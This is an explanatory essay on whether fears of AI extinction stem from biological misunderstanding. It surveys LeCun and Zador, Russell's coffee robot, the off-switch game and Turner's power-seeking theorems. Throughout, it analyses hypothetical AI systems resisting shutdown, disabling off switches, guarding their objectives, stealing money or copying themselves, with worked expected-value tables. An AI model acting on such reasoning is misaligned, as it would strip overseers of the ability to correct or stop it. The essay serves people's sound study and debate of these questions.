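# Do fears of AI extinction rest on computer scientists' misunderstanding of biology?

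## The claim and the ideas behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many of the researchers who build and study these systems take the possibility seriously. Others think the fear rests on a mistake about biology. They say that people who expect extinction imagine a computer program as a kind of animal that wants to live and has rivals. Some of these critics add that computer scientists miss the mistake because they rarely study biology.

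Sceptics doubt the risk of extinction on biological grounds, while risk proponents, who come from several disciplines, consider it serious. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives three of the proponents' high estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reprints Hinton's remark that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

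The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied the term to risks that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter on Bostrom's essay, argues that this definition is needlessly strict because it excludes mass suffering that humanity could survive. Sceptics and risk proponents disagree about an even narrower scenario, rogue AI, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Sceptics doubt this danger, but they readily accept that a person could use AI as a weapon or that a flawed program could malfunction in a nuclear command system.

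### Two claims that need separating

The *error claim* is that the arguments that AI could cause human extinction contain mistakes about biology. The *background claim* is that people accept those arguments because they lack training in biology. Either claim could be true without the other, though the two often appear together and the second seems to follow from the first.

The error claim and the background claim could each be true without the other. Even if the error claim is true, the mistake could come from films, from habits of mind that all humans share, or from a philosophical theory, and trained biologists might make it as often as anyone else. And if the background claim is true, and a course in ecology would have talked most worried programmers out of their worry, the course might still have misled them, because the danger could be real for reasons that ecology does not cover.

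The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the error claim means comparing the argument for extinction with what ecologists and neuroscientists have found. The background claim is about people, so testing it means finding out what many of them studied and what they believe, and comparing biologists with computer scientists who have thought about AI for equally long. Evidence about people's backgrounds and beliefs cannot settle whether AI is dangerous.

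Even a proven error about biology might not matter much, because an argument that uses a bad biological analogy only as an illustration is just as strong without it.

### How the dispute developed

Warnings about highly capable AI predate the current systems. The physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers raised the concern in 2014, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The best-known biological reply came in 2019, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection, the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies become more common in a population.

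In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, though not all of them expected extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who signed, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI threatened humanity's survival. He had taken the statement to mean that AI deserved about as much concern as pandemics and nuclear war, without panic.

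The statement drew several replies that summer. Some had little to do with biology. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from the online teaching company deeplearning.ai, compared the new fear with old scares about elevators and motor cars, though its writer also felt obliged to keep an open mind. An unusually blunt biological reply, *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), appeared in June on the blog Economics from the Top Down. It put the danger at "precisely zero" for any AI without a body that can maintain and reproduce itself. In July, the magazine Noema published the fullest version of the claim that such fears rest on a misunderstanding of biology. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues denied that superior intelligence is what makes one species wipe out another. They thought the future of people and AI was more likely to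 be mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, than competition.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, returned to the subject in his September 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*. In its final chapter, *Evolutionary Transition*, he describes AI as the latest in a series of mergers in which simpler living things formed larger ones, as when single cells joined to form animals.

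Some biologists, however, have argued that AI could be dangerous. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, published a week after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, drew warnings about AI from evolutionary biology. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI able to evolve could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and again in *What Does AI Want?*, whose subtitle gives the answer "nothing much". Boudry thinks they overestimate how close such a scenario is, but he agrees that the debate about AI risk pays too little attention to Darwin. This criticism applies to people who dismiss the risk as well as to people who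 fear it.

### Who blames a lack of training?

Scientists who publish under their own names mostly make the error claim but not the background claim. LeCun and Zador come near the background claim in one sentence, calling the reasoning behind AI takeover "puzzling" to a neuroscientist, which hints that a neuroscientist sees something other people miss. But they argue that humans confuse intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the history of our primate ancestors, and that explanation applies to zoologists as much as to programmers.

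Agüera y Arcas gives the clearest hint of this claim in print. Writing about people who expect an AI or an economy to grow for ever, he says that unlimited growth in any part of a living system makes little sense "to anyone who studies neuroscience or biology". Readers could easily infer that people who find it sensible have studied neither. But when he directly explains why people fear AI, he gives two other causes. One is an inherited preoccupation with rank. The other is utilitarianism, the moral theory that treats the good as a quantity to add up and maximise. He thinks it is no coincidence that so many utilitarians expect AI to end in extinction.

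Blake Richards, the neuroscientist and AI researcher who is first author of the Noema essay, has offered another explanation. In a tweet that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Response to Blake Richards*, he attributed half the appeal of worrying about superintelligence to the way it lets people, "particularly tech ppl", avoid hard questions about the present. Richards singles out people in tech, but he accuses them of evasion and doesn't mention what they studied.

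The background claim in its blunt form is found in comment threads, where commenters say that people who expect doom know mathematics and computing, know little else, and are unaware of this gap in their knowledge. In September 2026, a Hacker News commenter called areoform made a similar claim, though about ignorance of industry more than of biology. Responding to the report that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, areoform wrote, "I blame it on industrial illiteracy," and added that people do not realise how difficult it is to get anything done in the real world.

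Many readers will have heard this claim in conversation, but it is thinly documented. A serious sceptic could also decline, with some reason, to defend it, since LeCun and all four people who wrote the Noema essay work on AI themselves.

### The argument for extinction, and where biology meets it

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research project AI Impacts, set out a standard version of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), in order to list the holes in it. A compact version has four steps:

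1. People build AI systems that are more capable than they are and that pursue goals.
2. The objectives of some of these systems differ from what people want.
3. Those systems gain the means to act on their objectives.
4. People cannot stop them.

Grace gives three arguments for the part of step one that concerns goals. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so companies have a reason to build them. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. Finally, some theorists argue that a system that pursues goals loosely will pursue them more consistently over time.

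Step two turns on the word *objective*: what the makers of a system build or train it to achieve. They often write it as a reward function, a score that training pushes up, or as a loss function, a measure of error that training pushes down. Byrnes illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Given one reward function it learns chess. Given another, the same program would learn suicide chess, in which the player tries to lose. Byrnes infers that an AI with learning methods copied from the human brain would not thereby acquire friendliness or respect for norms; someone would have to supply human-like objectives as well. So the second step does not require malice in the machine. It requires only that people write down, or train in, something other than what they meant. (What a system is trained on and what it ends up trying to do can also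 come apart, which complicates the matter for both sides.)

The thesis of *instrumental convergence* links step two to the last two steps. It holds that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. On this reasoning, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has some reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and more electricity or money would help it too. The thesis doesn't refer to ancestors, instincts or genes, so many risk proponents say their case has no biological premise. Boudry replies that it has a contested psychological premise about how thinking and wanting are related.

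Steps three and four describe the future. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods on their own, hiding what they are doing, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds in the same article that some recent AI agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously.

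The biological objections strike at different places in this chain.

| Step | Biological objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems that pursue goals | Living things do not maximise any single quantity, so a capable AI need not do so either (Agüera y Arcas) |
| 2. Objectives that differ from ours | Drives for survival and dominance come from natural selection, which AI systems did not undergo (LeCun and Zador) |
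| 3. Means to act | Intelligence alone does not supply experiments, factories or a body |
| 4. No way to stop them | AI depends on people for power, chips and repair, so people can intervene, and a clever system would want to keep them alive (Richards and colleagues) |

The objections don't match the steps exactly. LeCun and Zador's objection also applies to step four, because a system with no wish to survive would not resist being switched off. AI's dependence on people supports two separate arguments, one about what people can do to a machine and one about what the machine would choose to do to them. If the machine needs its makers only until robots can run the mines and power stations, both arguments stop applying at that point, and Richards and colleagues accept that a fully automated economy would change the situation.

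Their best-known objection is that more intelligent species do not usually exterminate less intelligent ones. The table omits this objection because it addresses a different argument, which goes directly from "AI will be more intelligent than we are" to "AI will replace us" by analogy with evolution. People do argue this way, and the objection may well succeed against them. The four-step argument does not use the analogy, so someone who makes that argument can give the analogy up.

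Very little of the biological case disputes the first half of step one, the prediction that machines will outdo people. Richards and colleagues grant superintelligence for the sake of argument, describing it as an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Agüera y Arcas goes further and thinks current models are already general intelligences. The dispute is mostly about what goals such a machine would have and what it could do to achieve them.

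Some people who fear AI extinction also argue from biology. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose statement prompted the replies of 2023, has argued from natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains his view that competition among companies and armies is already selecting among AI systems and will favour selfish ones. People who work on AI safety also disagree with one another about biology. One example in Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* is how easy it would be to improve on bacteria, which bears on how much damage an AI could do at step three.

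## Does a drive to survive have to come from evolution?

LeCun and Zador's argument of 2019 has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals have drives to survive and to dominate because natural selection gave them those drives.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. So AI systems have no drive to survive or to dominate, unless someone builds one in.

The Scientific American article supports the first premise by separating intelligence from motive. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence doesn't supply the goal, any more than horns make an animal want to fight. Animals get their goals from instincts, which natural selection built into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.

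LeCun and Zador's evidence comes from two other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over access to females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

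The elephant example supports part of this argument. Nobody thinks bull elephants are much cleverer than cows, so intelligence can't explain why bulls fight for rank and cows don't. But the example is about dominance, and the argument must also support a conclusion about survival. A female elephant runs from danger even if she has no interest in rank. Similarly, a machine that didn't seek dominance could still be a problem if it resisted being switched off.

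There is also a gap in the logic. Natural selection produced survival drives in animals, but something else might produce them in machines. Birds and bats fly because their ancestors evolved wings, and aeroplanes fly without any ancestors. For the conclusion to follow, natural selection and deliberate design have to be the only two routes to a survival drive, and evidence about elephants can't establish that. (Hendrycks would dispute the second premise too, since he thinks competition already selects among AI systems. Most replies to LeCun and Zador grant it.)

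The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument four years earlier, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker also gave two reasons for calm that don't depend on biology. Engineers would build in safeguards, with the same common sense they apply to table saws and food processors, and AI was progressing so slowly that they would have plenty of time to learn from mistakes. The claim about slow progress was more plausible in 2015 than it is now.

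"Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote, and risk proponents agree with him. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) responded to the magazine publisher Michael Shermer, who had quoted Pinker's argument. Torres wrote that the worry is about a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal that conflicts with ours, and that no serious expert fears an evil or alpha-male one. Torres borrowed a question from Olle Häggström, who studies existential risk, about whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. If intelligence brings no goals of its own, it brings no concern for people either, so Pinker's premise is consistent with both his conclusion and Torres's.

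### Survival as a means to something else

A machine could also acquire a reason to survive from its task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper about tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called these tendencies drives only in the sense that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it always chooses the action most likely to achieve its goal, it will give a very low value to anything that lets people switch it off, and will act to prevent that. Omohundro thought the same reasoning would lead the robot to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He said it would behave "like a human sociopath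 obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's talk uses evolution only as a comparison. His argument depends on machines pursuing their goals consistently, so he describes what pushes agents towards consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and others can make money from them. Competitors punish this kind of inconsistency in an economy, and natural selection removes it from a species. Omohundro expected a machine that can rewrite itself to remove more of its inconsistencies than these pressures would, because it could look for ones that no rival had exploited yet.

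Omohundro's reasoning is an early statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom put in its usual form in 2012. Bostrom predicted that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals (goals pursued only as means), because these would help with many different final goals.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that it is much harder to show what agents will do than what would help them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

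### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook in September 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A reader saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell contributed a toy problem in the form of a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way.

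In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the problem, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

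Suppose a milder robot can only disable its own off switch, and that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95. The value of disabling the switch depends on what happens to robots that interfere with their switches.

| What happens if the robot interferes | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better choice |
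|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.01 chance that someone stops it | 0.95 | 0.99 | Disable |
| A 0.20 chance that someone stops it | 0.95 | 0.80 | Leave alone |
| A 0.01 chance that someone stops it, and a penalty of 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Leave alone |

In general, the robot does better to disable the switch whenever the chance that someone stops it, plus the penalty, is less than the chance that someone would otherwise have switched it off. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the robot evolved. So LeCun and Zador's conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that never evolved can have a reason to keep itself running if it plans ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

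But the same calculation shows that the reason isn't always decisive. Zador's main objection to Russell was that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate. In this example, retaliation raises the chance that someone stops the robot to 0.20. LeCun's main objection was that designers would add safeguards, and the penalty of 0.10 is a simple one. With these figures, either change is enough to outweigh the robot's reason.

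Other figures give a different result. If people become suspicious of the robot and the chance that they'll switch it off rises from 0.05 to 0.20, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.80. Disabling it is still worth 0.89 after the penalty, so the safeguard fails just when people most want to use the switch. It also fails if the delivery is worth 10 and the penalty stays at 0.10, because disabling the switch is then worth 9.8 and leaving it alone is worth 9.5. Retaliation has a similar weakness as a deterrent. It may fail against a more capable robot, because the chance that people can stop a robot depends partly on how capable it is.

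LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about that task, but his point is less reassuring for one that never ends, such as making as much money as possible in the stock market, which another commenter, Elliot Olds, had suggested.

### How the exchange left biology behind

Zador also argued that killing everyone would almost never be a robot's best strategy. A robot that isn't all-powerful would have to fear retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" that people had built to stop other robots from killing. An all-powerful robot would have many gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He thought people fixate on killing because it is one of the main solutions humans default to, although it isn't very common in nature.

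Russell found the protector robots "frankly terrifying" and said that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He seems to be right about the force field, which would spare people's lives but leave them unable to correct the machine.

LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding more later. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically, as a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself, or build a second machine specifically to neutralise it.

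In another argument from animals, he said that instrumental goals must be much weaker than hardwired ones, or non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. This bears directly on instrumental convergence, but it is weak evidence. An animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others, so Russell's reasoning doesn't imply that orangutans would try to.

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, citing social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

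Yoshua Bengio then summarised the discussion. In his account, LeCun and Zador began by saying that people would be stupid to give AI systems an instinct for dominance. Russell answered that an AI can behave dangerously without one if its objective fails to capture what people want. LeCun and Zador replied that people would program in rules to protect themselves. Russell doubted that the rules would ever be complete, and thought a powerful AI could exploit whatever they left out. Bengio concluded that the disagreement "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem", meaning the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He wasn't sure that we can. He suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of success might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Zador agreed with much of this summary, including that the problem was important and unsolved.

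By this point the argument no longer depended on examples from biology. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing bad side effects and correcting them. He said societies have done the same for millennia by passing laws to govern people, companies and governments, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly.

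LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that nobody can change. LeCun considered this risk low, and said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody set up fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity. LeCun also observed that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. The systems carried out what they had learned in training and could not depart from it. That description fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well.

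Instrumental convergence also makes it difficult to rely on later correction. Omohundro had argued in his talk that a machine will normally try to preserve its objective, because the best way to achieve its present goal is to keep that goal. If people change the coffee robot's objective to making tea, it will deliver as little coffee as if they had switched it off. LeCun's remedy works if people notice the fault while they can still change the machine. In his last comment in the thread, Bengio said that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and people have less time to react to them.

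### A robot that is unsure what people want

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines under control by turning off the power "at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues ask when a machine would let people switch it off. They write that a machine's incentive to preserve itself is "not caused by a built-in instinct", and they look for a design that removes that incentive.

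In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much the plan it is considering is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes the plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. If the robot waits, and the human can tell a good plan from a bad one, she will allow the plan if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.70. The robot does better by leaving her in control of the switch, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

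Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the plan is worth to the human, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. In the example, Δ is 0.70 − 0.40, or 0.30. They prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

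The result changes when the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.60 in the example, which is still better than acting at once. If she is wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 0.30, and the robot does better to go ahead without asking. In this simple case, the robot should wait as long as the human's error rate is below its own 30 per cent chance of being wrong about the plan. An overconfident robot would therefore be hard to stop. (Sometimes the robot should be hard to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.)

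Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little idea of what people want wouldn't be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, describes the need for a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the original game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

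The game also limits what Russell can claim. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the Facebook thread, Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. But his own paper describes a machine with a goal and a good reason to let people switch it off. The coffee robot has a reason to resist because its objective is fixed and it has no doubt about that objective. Russell told LeCun that nearly all AI systems of the time optimised an objective of this kind, and that the field should stop building them that way.

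### How many goals favour staying on?

The coffee robot is a single example, and a sceptic can reasonably ask how typical it is. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to answer this mathematically with Smith and other colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They cite LeCun and Zador among those who attribute the fear of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism, then examine what the best strategies for different objectives have in common.

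They start by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and R(s) is the reward for being in it now. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and V* is the total reward from the best possible strategy. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

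Counting objectives gives a similar result. If a robot must end up permanently in one of three states (shut down, in the kitchen or in the hall), there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to those states. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of them, and in the other four the robot's best strategy is to stay on. With nine rooms instead of two, shutdown would have the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible orders.

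Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this, which also cover environments that involve chance. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, they replace the usual scoring with arbitrary rewards for different states. Under most reward functions, an optimal agent still avoids dying immediately, because death leads only to the "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. They infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

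Turner (2022) went further in his doctoral thesis, writing that since most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorems beyond perfect decision-makers to a wide range of decision-making procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting.

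Turner was still working out his definitions at the time of the Facebook exchange, and he later reviewed it harshly. He thought LeCun and Zador made one good point, that people choose an AI's objective and have no obvious reason to choose one that rewards seeking power. But he complained that nobody in the thread had seen that they should fix an environment, state their beliefs about which objectives an AI might have, and then debate how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy, or that training would produce it. Russell had shown only that one objective in one environment leads to trouble. Zador came closest to discussing probabilities when he said that killing everyone would almost never be the best strategy, but that is a different claim from saying that an AI would rarely avoid shutdown.

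Turner has since come to doubt how much his first theorems reveal about real AI systems. He now considers it misleading to reason about AI risk in terms of perfectly optimal strategies, and he thinks the 2022 version is more likely to apply to realistic agents. He also rejects his earlier assumption that a reward function specifies a system's goal. In many cases, he says, reward acts more like a setting that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the system. If so, counting reward functions doesn't directly show what trained systems will pursue.

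Turner and colleagues had pointed out some of the limits themselves. Their count treats every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good objectives and some reshufflings are more likely than others. They also said they didn't yet formally understand when a power-seeking strategy would disempower anyone else.

Thorstad develops both points. He argues that wanting to stay on is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, and that an agent that likes to keep its options open might even lose some by removing people it could make deals with. To test the counting argument, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the robot can never return. If Dreamland has 20 states and the waking world has only the kitchen and the hall, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten elevenths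 of the possible reward orderings. By the logic of the theorems, most robots should then choose to go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a clever robot would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

His other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so the values it might have had matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives those two outcomes were swapped, he would become a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of reshuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he came close to being one, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others. Thorstad thinks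 a superintelligent machine with imperfect training could still reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a prediction about how training affects a machine's values, and the theorems don't model training.

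## Where an AI system's motives come from

Thorstad's prediction concerns how a system that learns comes to want one thing rather than another. In the human brain, learning and wanting seem to be partly separate, and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins uses that separation to argue against fears of AI extinction in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He distinguishes the neocortex, which learns models of the world, such as how a coffee cup feels or what traffic signals mean, from older regions of the brain, which produce hunger, sexual desire and the fear of death.

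Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, says Hawkins advises engineers to copy the way the neocortex builds models and leave out the old brain. His answer to the writer Sam Harris follows from this advice. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a commentary on their disagreement, Harris argued that with something so complex, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger, however careful people are. Hawkins agreed that there is a risk but denied that it is existential, because a machine would have only the parts of a brain that people chose to give it.

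Hawkins improves on LeCun and Zador by identifying the tissue that produces the drives. An engineer who doesn't copy that tissue therefore has a specific reason to expect a machine without those drives.

But a model of the world doesn't choose actions by itself, just as a road map doesn't choose a route. To turn the model into a machine that runs a laboratory or a business, engineers have to add something that chooses between actions, and a machine that chooses actions to achieve a goal can have the same reason as the coffee robot to stay switched on. Hawkins's argument is therefore strong for a machine that only answers questions, but much weaker for one that acts.

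### What else the old brain supplies

In *Response to Blake Richards*, his 2022 reply to the neuroscientist, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain in a similar way but draws the opposite conclusion. He claims that well over 90 per cent of the human brain's volume, including the whole cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum, learns during a person's lifetime. The genome more or less fixes the rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, and Byrnes thinks circuits there produce the innate drives. He compares these drives to loss functions because they determine what the learning part of the brain learns to pursue.

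On this view, an engineer who copies only the learning part leaves out the fear of death, as Hawkins hopes, but also leaves out friendship, the sense of justice, envy and the desire for status. Because these social instincts appear in every culture, Byrnes infers that they have a genetic basis. So someone would have to supply a suitable objective, as with AlphaZero and its two kinds of chess.

Byrnes doesn't think anyone knows which loss functions would make a brain-like AI try to bring about a peaceful and flourishing world. He says nobody even knows which ones would produce an AI that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity.

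Innate brain circuits can't refer directly to ideas that a person learns later. A mother may want her children to have fulfilling lives, but her genes can't contain the idea of a fulfilling life. They can only build circuits that produce simpler signals, from which the wish somehow develops. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to find out what those signals are and how they lead to friendship or envy, because the answer might show engineers how to produce similar moral intuitions in a machine. He isn't entirely reassured by that prospect, since humans often behave badly despite having those intuitions.

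In the comments below his reply, Byrnes pointed out that almost nobody wants to exterminate humanity. He doubted that a much cleverer person with the same instincts and experiences would reliably come to want it, though he mostly said he didn't know. This offers some comfort, but it depends on the human drives that Hawkins would leave out of an AI.

Hawkins could answer that a machine with no drives would not want to harm anyone. Byrnes can accept that, because his argument depends on somebody giving such a machine an objective. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to stop everyone on earth from ever doing so.

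### Tools, and systems that make tools

Richards and Byrnes disagreed about how general such a machine could be. In the podcast interview that Byrnes was replying to, Richards appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method outperforms every other across all possible tasks.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Each of three closed boxes contains a 0 or a 1. A learner opens the first two and guesses what is in the third. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the learner finds in the first two, two possibilities remain, one with a 0 in the third box and one with a 1. So any rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight cases. A rule such as "the third box matches the second" does better than chance only if the person who filled the boxes favoured that pattern.

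Richards said that the theorem can't rule out a system that is good at everything people care about, because it also covers many bizarre tasks that nobody needs a machine to do. He said humans prove that a machine could be as general as a human, and that one could perhaps be somewhat more general. But, relying on intuition, he didn't expect a single system to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

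Byrnes replied by putting the words "building a system for" in front of each item on the list. He imagined giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers, money to hire technicians and 30 years. Von Neumann might well have built a program that folds proteins and, in another 30 years, a robot that directs traffic. The two tasks have little in common, but designing and building a system to do a task takes much the same skill each time.

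This is the basis of Byrnes's distinction between two ways to picture an advanced AI. One is a tool like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and does nothing else. The other is a system that, when someone asks it to fold proteins, downloads AlphaFold, or reads the papers and invents AlphaFold if it doesn't exist yet. He suspected that Richards was talking about the second while picturing the first. Richards had raised a similar possibility himself, comparing such a system to a society whose specialists call on one another. He wondered whether it would count as general intelligence, and Byrnes thought it obviously would.

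Motives matter for the second kind of system because it has to choose its own intermediate steps. Byrnes imagines one whose goal is to invent a better solar cell. More computing power would speed up its simulations, but computing power costs money, and one way to get money is to steal it. AlphaFold doesn't make choices of this kind. People who picture AlphaFold when they hear about dangerous AI are right to find talk of its motives silly, but their conclusion doesn't extend to systems that choose their own steps.

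In 2022 the second kind was hypothetical. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a language model (a program that learns to predict text) that could name the right software for analysing a virus protein but couldn't run it. Language models can now run software. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists sending emails, querying databases and executing code as examples of what a language model with internet access can do.

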